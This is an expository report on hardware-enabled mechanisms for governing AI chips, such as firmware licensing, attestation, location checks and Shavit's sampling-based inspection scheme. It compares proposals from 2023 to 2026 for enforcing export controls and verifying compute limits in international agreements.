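# Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms for AI Chips: Design Options and Classification

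## AI chips, their security features, and what counts as a hardware-enabled mechanism

A hardware-enabled governance mechanism is a feature of an AI chip, or of the equipment around it, that helps prove or enforce compliance with a rule about the chip's use. The rule may concern the country where the chip runs, the company that runs it or the size of the job it works on. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data center graphics processing units (GPUs). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them would therefore leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

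Hardware that enforces rules is already common in consumer products. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks the installation of unauthorized applications. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* notes that Nvidia limited the cryptocurrency-mining performance of some GPUs to keep them available for gaming. The companies set these rules for their own reasons, whereas governance proposals would use similar techniques to enforce rules set by governments, alone or by agreement.

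### What a government learns after the sale

The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip after it left the country. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, an official blacklist. A smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler founded a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. CNAS argued that because officials cannot tell harmless buyers from fronts, they apply blanket controls that also restrict many harmless users.

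A customer can also rent computing power from a cloud provider without any chip crossing a border. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in restricting such remote access, while new licensing had reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The memo criticizes these moves for sending mixed signals about how far the government wants to influence what happens after chips are shipped.

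Rules about training have a similar gap. Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of what the model may be able to do. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

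### From the die to the data center

An AI chip sits inside several layers of equipment, and a mechanism can use any of them. The table shows these layers for one product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, based on a technical account of the Rubin platform by NVIDIA. The rack's contents come from NVIDIA's product page, and the server's come partly from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

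| Layer | What it is | In the Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Die | One piece of silicon with circuits on it | Two compute dies in each GPU |
| Package | The unit that holds one or more dies, often with memory; usually what people mean by "a GPU" | One Rubin GPU, with 288 GB of fast memory |
| Board | A circuit board that connects packages | A "superchip" with one general-purpose processor (CPU) and two GPUs |
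| Server | A computer in its own casing, here called a compute tray | Two superchips, hence four GPUs, and eight network cards |
| Rack | A cabinet of servers and switches | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that work as one machine |
| Data center | The building, with its power, cooling and network | Many racks; Nvidia also sells a 40-rack system |

The number of chips in a rack depends on whether one counts packages or dies. The 72 in "Vera Rubin NVL72" refers to packages, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Each package holds two GPU dies, so an inspector who counted dies would reach 144 for the same rack. A legal limit on "the number of chips" would have to specify which to count.

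Most of these layers contain firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start it and control its hardware. GPUs, network cards and switches each have their own firmware. The server's main board has several more pieces, including the BIOS or UEFI, which starts the machine before the operating system loads. Another piece runs the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely.

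Firmware is useful for governance because the maker can update it after the chip has left the factory. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a firmware update that would add a licensing feature, which would disable a chip that lacks an up-to-date license from a regulator. The paper estimates that existing chips could support the scheme within a year if they have certain fairly common security features.

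### The security features underneath

Nearly every proposal builds on a handful of techniques that computer makers developed for other purposes.

The most basic security feature is the digital signature. A device or company holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has changed the message since. Nvidia signs its GPU firmware this way, so the check fails if someone alters even a single character of the firmware.

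Such a check gives little protection if an attacker can replace the part of the device that performs it. Designers therefore start with a root of trust, the part of the chip that all its other security checks depend on, which usually holds a secret key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on two generations of Nvidia products. The root of trust is on the die and verifies both the firmware and a key fused into the GPU, which establishes the chip's identity.

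Secure boot extends that trust to the software that starts the machine. Each program checks the signature on the next one before handing over control. On an ordinary server, the main board stores certificates from operating system vendors such as Microsoft or Red Hat, and startup halts if the first program to load has no valid signature. On the GPU, secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The chip's buyer does not receive the signing key, so the maker keeps control over which firmware will run. Many governance proposals rely on this control.

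Secure boot works inside the machine and by itself tells an outsider nothing. Attestation does: it is a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware or state, which an outside party can check. O'Gara and colleagues set out the steps:

1. The device creates a key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and shares the public key.
2. The device collects measurements, for example of the firmware it has loaded.
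3. The security module signs the measurements with the private key.
4. The verifier, the party that checks the evidence, uses the public key to confirm that the measurements came from that device.

Google uses a system of this kind to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. According to NVIDIA's documentation, attestation of its GPUs proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers network cards and switches. Attestation of this sort doesn't prove lawful use, because a smuggled GPU can be genuine and run authentic firmware. A governance mechanism therefore has to add something to what the chip attests, such as its location or a count of the work it has done.

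The last technique, the trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. If a hospital rents a GPU from a cloud company to analyze patient records, the company's staff cannot read the records while the GPU processes them. The hospital can first request an attestation report and proceed only if it is valid, as ACM Queue explains for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since extended the protected area from single GPUs to the whole Vera Rubin rack.

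The same environment could also be used for governance. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a developer using it to prove a claim to an outside verifier, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over sensitive data. The verifier can trust the claim because the developer could not have forged the proof. This use requires stronger hardware security than the hospital's, because the party with a motive to cheat may have physical possession of the chip. CNAS cautions that makers of commercial versions do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

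### The definition and its border cases

O'Gara and colleagues define hardware-enabled mechanisms as solutions that advance AI policy goals through functionality embedded in the hardware used to develop and run AI systems. Their definition covers network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and it includes firmware or driver changes that use existing hardware features, such as secure boot. CNAS's late 2024 definition is similar but places more emphasis on security, with its reference to "secure components" in the chips or related hardware.

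Together, the two definitions suggest a practical test, which assumes that the machine's operator wants to cheat and controls all of its ordinary software. If a hardware feature would still hinder a false report or a forbidden use, the arrangement is a hardware-enabled mechanism. A mechanism is weak if a determined attacker may get past the feature, but it still qualifies.

An export ban is not a hardware-enabled mechanism, because it changes nothing inside the chip and has no further effect on a chip that has evaded it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US rule published in the Federal Register that October, identifies the controlled products by their export classification and sets conditions on their export. A ban can still encourage hardware-enabled mechanisms. Alongside the rule, the Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware that would limit the training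 of large models with worrying capabilities, and suggested that it could exempt chips with such hardware from some of the controls.

A cloud provider's identity checks also fall outside the definition, because a regulator who reads the provider's customer records depends on the provider's honesty and care. Ansari's list of 20 "hardware-level" mechanisms is broader and includes identity checks, cloud billing records and the monitoring of a building's power use. These all help to govern hardware, and some are much closer to being usable than anything on a chip. But they depend on institutions, so they have to be judged by their audits and penalties rather than by the security of keys and resistance to tampering that matter for a chip feature. The two kinds of mechanism can also work together. For example, a regulator could issue operating licenses (signed messages that permit a particular chip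 to run) only to customers who had passed an identity check. In that case, only the license would count as hardware-enabled.

The monitoring program on the host server is harder to classify. Data center operators already use management software that shows in detail how their chips are connected and what the chips are doing. O'Gara and colleagues note that this software may be the easiest source of information when the operator cooperates, but they doubt that regulators could rely on it without making tampering easy. An ordinary monitoring program is not a hardware-enabled mechanism, because the operator can edit it or its output. It would become one if it ran in a trusted execution environment and the chip signed its reports.

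Physical inspection is done by people, so it is not itself a hardware-enabled mechanism. Export officials have long practiced it, and CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* mentions both checks before licensing and inspections afterwards. Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with a registry of owners and locations, but they can learn much less about how the chips are used. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would let an inspector in a data center tell them apart. A tamper-evident enclosure around the chip, which shows afterwards that someone interfered with it, would give inspectors something to look for and would count as part of a hardware-enabled mechanism. Inspectors might also install the mechanism.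 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they could retrofit existing chips with FlexHEG devices, which are proposed secure processors and enclosures that apply updatable rules.

### One imaginary chip

Every mechanism has five parts: something it measures, a rule, a decision, a response, and a party that receives the result.

An American company sells a GPU to a cloud provider abroad on the condition that the chip stays in the buyer's country and stops after 2,000 hours of use unless a license issuer renews its permission. Before the chip ships, it generates a key pair, and the company records the public key in a registry with the buyer's name.

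The chip measures how many hours it works. AI chips already have counters for finding performance problems, but users can reset them, so O'Gara and colleagues call instead for secure meters outside the user's control and counters that keep their value when the power is off. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, also times the chip's replies to set an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

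The rule's 2,000-hour limit is in the signed license in the chip's memory, and its condition about the country is in the issuer's files. The chip compares its count with the limit, and the issuer looks at the timing of the replies to decide whether to renew the license. The chip then either gets a new license or stops. The issuer receives the chip's signed reports and may pass them to the export agency.

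After 500 hours the cloud provider secretly sells the GPU to someone in a prohibited country. The license is still valid, so the new owner can use the chip for another 1,500 hours, about two months of continuous work. Then the license needs to be renewed. The chip's replies now reach the landmark server too late to show that it is still nearby, so the issuer refuses the renewal and the chip stops working. The export agency also has a lead, because the registry names the provider that bought the chip.

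Small changes to the design would change this outcome a good deal. With a limit of 200 hours, the new owner would have had at most 200 hours of use, but the honest buyer would have needed ten times as many renewals. If the chip could report but not stop, the agency would have the same lead and the new owner would have a working GPU. Five questions bring out such differences, and they serve here to sort the proposals:

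1. Which policy does the mechanism serve: location, authorization, metering or limits on workloads?
2. Does it produce evidence, or does it restrict use?
3. Where does it sit, between the die and the data center?
4. Can anyone change its rules after the chip has shipped, and if so, who?
5. What does it do when it detects a violation?

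## How the proposals developed from 2023 to 2026

Five months after US chip controls began, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to enforce a different kind of rule, agreed limits on training large AI models. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had breached these limits. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

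Shavit considered both a regulator overseeing domestic companies and governments checking each other's compliance with an international agreement, much as Russia let US inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties. In both cases, the party training the model may want to break the rule, but only if it can still look compliant. Shavit therefore sought the smallest set of checkable actions that would let a verifier detect violations with high probability.

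One proposal covers the chip, the data center and the supply chain. On the chip, firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At the data center, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, and the verifier confirms that the run would have produced those snapshots. In the supply chain, governments record who owns which chips, so that nobody can train on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read their logs and look for signs of tampering.

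### How many inspectors?

Shavit also estimated how much inspection such a system would need, with this formula:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC)(1 − e<sup>−fM</sup>))] × (M ÷ T)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in every period of M days, and p is the desired probability of catching the violation. The owner has C chips, each of which performs a operations per day and saves an average of f snapshots per day. The run lasts T days. H counts only the operations the run performs after crossing the legal limit, because earlier snapshots don't show a violation. The fraction H ÷ aTC is the share of the owner's chips that the run must occupy, and the factor with e is the chance that a given chip used in the run saved at least one snapshot during the period.

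Suppose an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100s and uses about 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspection period is 30 days. The verifier would have to inspect 771 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run, or 24,300 if the run were the size of GPT-3's, which is about 30 times smaller. The method is therefore practical only for rules about very large models.

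Shavit estimated that a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one person can inspect 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries keep their nuclear commitments, had 280 in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

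It also assumes that every relevant chip is enrolled. Shavit conceded that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Some newer chips would also need an exemption, because firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling. The guarantee would then cover only the chips an owner had agreed to enroll.

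Shavit thought it might be possible to prevent or reverse future export controls if the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for controlled chips and verify those uses.

### The Commerce Department's request

In October 2023 the Commerce Department raised the possibility of a similar exchange, this time with chip companies. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published a new chip rule in the Federal Register with seven questions for public comment. In the second, BIS offered to exempt chips whose hardware limits the training of large models. BIS particularly wanted to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips.

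In BIS's example, a product might contain up to 256 AI chips that communicate with each other at high speed, while traffic between the product and the outside world would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device could identify itself to the others with a digital signature, using a private key held in a tamperproof root of trust. Customers could still train small and medium models, but the slow outside connection would hinder them from combining many such products to train a large one. BIS asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of cost, timeline and demand.

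Shavit's chips would keep records but would not block any training. In the BIS example, the chips themselves would make the forbidden training difficult, so no records or inspectors are needed. The United States could also set the limit alone, without an agreement with China.

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and their colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, took up the BIS question. They followed it closely enough to repeat its heading in their subtitle, as the copy of RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* shows. One of the two mechanisms they discussed, Fixed Set, resembles the BIS example because chips could communicate at high speed only with preauthorized members of a pod, a group of chips joined by fast links.

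The RAND team's other mechanism was Offline Licensing. According to Ansari, a chip would fall to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license expired, and the team compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts processor features in a similar way. Because an issuer can refuse to renew a license for any reason, the design can support rules about who owns chips and where they are, as well as rules about large training runs.

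### On-chip governance

In the same month, Aarne, Fist and Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* for CNAS. They asked the broader question of whether governments could implement their policies on the chips themselves and change export rules through a software update. They divided the possible mechanisms into "verification", in which another party can check a user's claim about how a chip is used, and "operating licenses". An issuer can help enforce verification by withholding a license from a user who refuses a legally required check.

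CNAS put export control enforcement first and international agreements later. It also hoped that chip mechanisms would let governments consider alternatives to slow, complex structures such as the IAEA, which Shavit had used as a model.

The change of aim made the hardware problem harder. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Shavit's rule-breaker, who wants to look compliant, fits the covert one. A tamper-evident chip may be enough in that setting if inspectors can visit occasionally. A smuggler's customer has no reason to let inspectors in, so evidence of tampering would go unseen and would not deter anyone. The chip itself therefore has to resist tampering. CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates, then moving to tamper-evident devices and eventually to tamper-proof ones, which would reduce the need for inspections.

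Sastry and colleagues were more doubtful in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024). They examined computing power in general as a way to govern AI, including the records cloud providers already keep. As Ansari reports, they called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", and warned that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registries. They also described a scheme in which a training run starts only after all required parties cryptographically sign it.

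A month earlier, CNAS had written that much of the required functionality was already in widespread use. Both statements can be true, because companies had deployed secure boot and attestation for their own purposes, but nobody had shown that these features would hold up against an owner determined to defeat them. CNAS also said that they needed hardening first.

### Licenses, locations and guarantees

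The next papers were narrower and more technical. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposed firmware-based licensing in April 2024. Its title presents the proposal as a tool against smuggling, but its abstract opens with preventing unregulated training of potentially dangerous frontier models. The same year, Brass and Aarne studied how landmark servers could check a chip's location, which mattered most for export enforcement.

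In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, hosted on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, returned to the subject of international agreements. It starts from the premise that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort to flout them would succeed. The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the hardware's checks and that governments be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

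The BIS example shows why the second requirement matters. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second is useful only while large-scale training needs faster connections. Ansari cites a claim that developers can now distribute such training with a hundredth of the bandwidth. If the limit is fixed in the silicon, a government has to wait for a new generation of chips to correct it.

Treaty work continued throughout 2024, although most policy proposals in Washington concerned exports. CNAS's December 2024 working paper, written with Tao Burga of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also concerned exports. It replaced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" with "hardware-enabled mechanisms" (HEMs), which is more accurate because the January report had already included hardware around the chip.

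Lawmakers used another term, "chip security mechanisms". According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require these mechanisms in high-performance AI chips before export. CSIS presents the bill as a response to illicit procurement, and cites an estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips had reached China through gray markets. "Chip security" sounds less like surveillance of customers than "compute monitoring", the term Shavit used in 2023, but the bill could require some of the same functions, such as periodic location reports from chips.

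### Who would pay for the research

CNAS argued in January 2024 that chip companies would have to do the large majority of the research and development, because the mechanisms had to go into commercial chips. It suggested motivating them with an "advance export market commitment". The Commerce Department would promise, for example, to relax its licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to new countries, once a company had built a specified set of security features. Because export controls cost the companies substantial revenue, the promise could motivate them without any public spending. Outside laboratories could still do some of the work, such as designing tamper-proof enclosures. CNAS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to arrange government funding for that part with the defense research agency DARPA and other public bodies.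 It also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current chips.

In December, CNAS (2024) repeated the call for public funding and named more possible sources, including the National Semiconductor Technology Center and the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons. It kept the offer of market access, now as conditional export licensing. The Commerce Department would define a set of features, and exported hardware that had them would be exempt from new restrictions.

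rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* turns the offer around. Existing controls would stay in place, and the government would expand them only for less secure chips. A company would then build in the features to avoid losing a market, whereas the request of 2023 had held out the prospect of regaining one. The difference matters for research funding, because a company can put a firmer value on sales it already makes than on an exemption it may never receive.

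*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, justifies funding this research mainly on arms control grounds. It credits nuclear non-proliferation with limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries, and notes that the United States and China have committed to keep AI systems out of nuclear command and control. It argues that agreements on AI will be hard to reach without a way to "trust, but verify". CNAS gave the Commerce Department a different justification for funding much the same hardware security.

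### Both aims together

O'Gara and colleagues drew on an interdisciplinary workshop held in August 2024 to examine how hardware could support responsible AI development and which problems researchers had yet to solve. The program of a 2025 machine learning workshop lists ten authors for their paper, including Kulp of the RAND paper and Petrie of the licensing design. The mechanisms they discuss include location verification, offline licensing, and verifiable training and inference. Shavit's framework had mostly left out inference, which is the use of a model after training. O'Gara and colleagues treated verifiable reports and policy enforcement as uses of the same hardware, and they did not tie that hardware to export controls or a treaty.

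The FlexHEG proposal grew into three reports in 2025 that were more cautious about politics. Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues as saying that fully automatic compliance checks on the device are "unlikely to be feasible", partly because countries would see them as a violation of sovereignty. They proposed operating licenses that need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. The license had entered the discussion in RAND's response to a US export rule, and it now gave several governments a way to share control.

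Ansari finds the same shift in other treaty proposals of the period. Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines offline licensing with chip registries and hard caps on the number of operations. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In April 2026, Ansari asked whether engineers could build what these policies assume. The paper merges overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, rates how ready each one is, and matches them to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty, and self-regulation by industry. Ansari complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all of the earlier literature without engaging with the technology in detail. This criticism fits several of the treaty proposals but not the field as a whole. Shavit had specified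 how firmware would take and sign its snapshots, and Ansari's account of a later Petrie design gives the number of transistors in each licensing circuit.

### One mechanism in several boxes

By 2026 there were several schemes for classifying the mechanisms, and they classified different things. The operating license is the best example of this because it appears in nearly all of the schemes.

| Source | What the categories describe | Categories | Where an operating license goes |
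|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Place of intervention | Chip, data center, supply chain | Nowhere, because the chips only keep records |
| RAND | Complete designs | Fixed Set, Offline Licensing | Offline Licensing |
| CNAS, January 2024 | Proof of use or permission to use | Verification, operating licenses | Operating licenses |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Capabilities of the hardware | Verifiable training and inference, location verification, offline licensing | Offline licensing |
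| rebuilding.tech | Goals of export policy | Effective oversight, rule enforcement | Rule enforcement |
| Ansari | Function in governance | Monitoring (7 mechanisms), verification (6), enforcement (7) | Verification and enforcement |

Ansari splits the license between verification and enforcement because a licensed chip does both in sequence. It first checks a signed certificate, which the paper classifies under verification as a form of remote attestation. If the certificate has expired, the chip slows down or stops, which is enforcement. Petrie's later design, in which thousands of small circuits across a chip each need periodic permission to continue, falls into all three of Ansari's categories. The circuits count down a usage allowance (monitoring), check the license (verification) and halt the logic they control (enforcement).

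Location checks also fall into different categories, in their case because the same measurement may lead to different responses. rebuilding.tech counts them as oversight because they can reveal that someone has moved a chip to a restricted country. Ansari similarly lists location tracking under monitoring, but discusses under enforcement "region locking", where the chip disables functions if it cannot verify its location.

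The proposals treat limits on cluster size in different ways. In RAND's scheme, such a limit is one of two complete designs, while Ansari classifies it as enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues, however, include the configuration of a training cluster among the facts that hardware could report. To apply a rule about cluster size, a regulator could thus ask how many chips worked together on a job, which requires trustworthy records, or have the hardware prevent more than a certain number from working together, which requires control over the connections between chips.

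The categories also affect the count. Ansari lists FlexHEG under monitoring because it counts operations, under verification because it can prove claims, and under enforcement because it can disable a chip. These entries all describe the same guarantee processor in the same enclosure, so the total of 20 reflects functions more than devices. A government comparing the costs of two entries should first check whether both rely on the same processor.

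## Producing evidence versus restricting use

Hardware-enabled mechanisms either produce evidence or restrict use. An evidence mechanism produces a record or signed claim that someone else has to act on, while a restriction mechanism makes the device itself enforce a limit. For example, a speed camera produces evidence, whereas a limiter that keeps a truck below 90 kilometers per hour restricts use.

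Mechanisms that produce evidence depend more on institutions than mechanisms that restrict use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies three components of an international AI agreement: the rules, an institutional structure that settles disputes and penalizes violations, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. Evidence affects a violator only if the institutions act on it, whereas a restriction lets the chip block the forbidden use without a prior ruling.

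### How Shavit's chips would produce evidence

Shavit's scheme of 2023 is a detailed example of an evidence mechanism. It relies on the fact that the weights of a large model do not fit on one chip, so developers split them and each chip holds a part. That part can serve as a fingerprint of the training run:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in false weights just before each copy.
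2. The copy goes into the owner's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of it, a short string that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the copy. It can keep the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to.
3. The owner saves a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the whole model. At first the verifier receives only hashes of this transcript.
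4. The verifier picks chips at random from a registry of owners. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centers can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. The verifier tests whether the declared transcript would have produced the snapshot, by re-running a few short segments of the training. The results only have to match approximately, because hardware noise makes two runs of the same training drift apart.
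6. If the transcript passes, a program works out the relevant facts from it, such as the number of operations or the type of data, and compares them with the rule.

The re-running happens on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The verifier learns the result but never sees the data or the model.

Shavit included physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can undermine its signed reports. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from an inspector, so the damage would be evidence of tampering.

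Checking the transcript is the least developed part of the scheme. It builds on Proof-of-Learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for developers to prove that they had trained a model. Other researchers have since produced false transcripts that passed its checks. Shavit's problem is harder because the owner knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power to make a false one than the original run took. Requiring the owner to log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know what the snapshots will contain, is a partial remedy. It is not obvious how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance. In 2026, Ansari still rated proof of training as needing research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes re-running some declared workloads,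 and calls the mutually trusted computers this would require "a tall order".

### How many chips to inspect

A simple calculation shows the principle behind Shavit's sampling formula. Let f be the share of an owner's chips that are in breach (in Shavit's formula, the same letter stands for snapshots per day). Let d be the highest acceptable probability of missing all of them. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, so n chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to d and solving for n gives:

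n = ln(d) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 1 percent of the chips are in breach and the verifier accepts a 5 percent risk of missing all of them, n is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or about 300 inspections. The table gives the numbers for this and other cases, rounded up to whole inspections.

| Share of chips in breach | 10% risk of missing all | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
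| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Cutting the risk of missing a violation from 10 percent to 1 percent only doubles the number of inspections needed, but detecting a violation whose share is ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

The formula does not include the size of the owner's stock, so about 300 inspections are enough for a 1 percent share whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million. But a training run of a given size and length needs a certain number of chips, which is a smaller share of a larger stock. A run on 1,000 chips occupies 1 percent of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1 percent of a stock of a million, which is why Shavit's inspection numbers rise with the stock.

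The formula makes four assumptions:

- The verifier picks at random from a complete list. The result says nothing about chips that are missing from the registry.
- The owner cannot find out which chips the verifier will pick in time to swap them or clean up their records.
- The inspector recognizes every chip in breach. If inspections catch only half of them, a 1 percent share counts as 0.5 percent and the verifier needs about 600 inspections.
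- The draws are independent. This is nearly true for a large stock. If ten chips out of only 1,000 are in breach, about 260 inspections are enough, because the verifier never picks the same chip twice.

For ten chips out of 1,000, Shavit calculates that a 90 percent chance of detection requires 243 inspections a year, compared with 230 in the table. Shavit's figure is higher because it accounts for the about 5 percent of chips in the run that would, by chance, save no snapshot during a 30-day inspection period.

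An owner can do little to avoid detection by changing the number of chips in a run. Shavit calculated that using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 percent, because the inspectors have more rounds in which to find them. Using more chips does not help either, since the expected number of snapshots stays the same. Collusion is a bigger problem, because if several companies each lend a few chips to a shared run, the share of chips in breach at any one company may be tiny. Shavit proposes sampling all the companies as if they were one owner, which would probably be feasible only for the very largest runs.

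### Evidence that nobody acts on

After a chip is found in breach, someone still has to collect the evidence, judge whether it shows a violation and impose a penalty. The mechanism fails if any of these steps fails.

The location reports that the Chip Security Act would require can be hard to judge. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centers deliberately have no internet connection, so a missing report does not prove that anyone has moved the chip. An official would have to investigate, but CSIS finds that BIS, the export control office, lacks the staff and tools to monitor chips across complex supply chains, which could limit the value of more reports.

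Evidence can also go out of date. In the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS describes, the chips left for China after the inspection. Repeated random checks of serial numbers, as in Shavit's scheme, could have alerted the authorities that the chips were gone. Shavit would treat an owner's refusal of these checks as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but a government would still have to be willing to act on it.

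### Limits that the device applies itself

With a restriction, people do most of their work before the chip is used. They decide on the rule and build or load it into the device. The device then takes the necessary measurements, compares them with the rule and applies the limit. RAND's Fixed Set design works this way.

A limit on a chip's use fails if the owner can remove it. Ansari reports that the security features of Nvidia's H100 do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. A mechanism that only restricts use sends no reports, so others might not find out if an owner removed the limit.

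Ansari argues that even a government could not plausibly afford to physically alter thousands of chips one by one. A compromise at the design or manufacturing stage is more serious because it could affect a whole production run. The cost argument is also weaker for smaller violations. Shavit's year-long run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for example, would need only 314 altered chips.

A restriction can also trigger by mistake. If a chip misclassified a climate model as AI training, a logging mechanism would save some unnecessary snapshots, while a mechanism that blocked training would stop the climate model from running.

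### Mixed cases

Many proposals combine the two kinds, and it helps to ask of each what happens if nobody does anything.

CNAS suggests combining location checks, which produce evidence, with operating licenses, which restrict use. A chip keeps running if an official ignores an ordinary location report, but it stops when its license expires if an official ignores a renewal request. Under the combination, official neglect is therefore less useful to smugglers but can also shut down an honest owner's chips. Ansari notes a related open question about what should happen when several parties must approve a training run and one of them does not respond.

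Shavit's scheme also has a mixed version, in which the chip, instead of storing the hash, signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The chip resumes work only after the server acknowledges receipt. This makes the records harder to lose or hide, but a chip that otherwise only logs its work now also stops when its connection fails.

Evidence can also show that a restriction is in place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on the FlexHEG design, describes "binding commitments", in which owners voluntarily place their chips under a rule that they cannot remove for some time and that others can verify. For example, a company might limit the size of its training runs and let a competitor check that the limit is active. The competitor would need only a signed statement about the rule (an attestation), not a record of what the company trained.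 But the attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it, because an owner who could defeat both the limit and the attestation could keep reporting a limit that no longer worked.

The FlexHEG report distinguishes binding commitments from "discretionary enforcement", in which a device needs an authority's approval for some or all of its actions. Both restrict use, but a binding commitment applies a rule the owner accepted in advance, whereas discretionary enforcement leaves later decisions to the authority.

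### Which should come first?

One argument for starting with mechanisms that produce evidence is that their errors do less harm. A false location report may lead to an unnecessary inquiry, but a wrongly triggered limit can halt a company's work before the company has a chance to respond.

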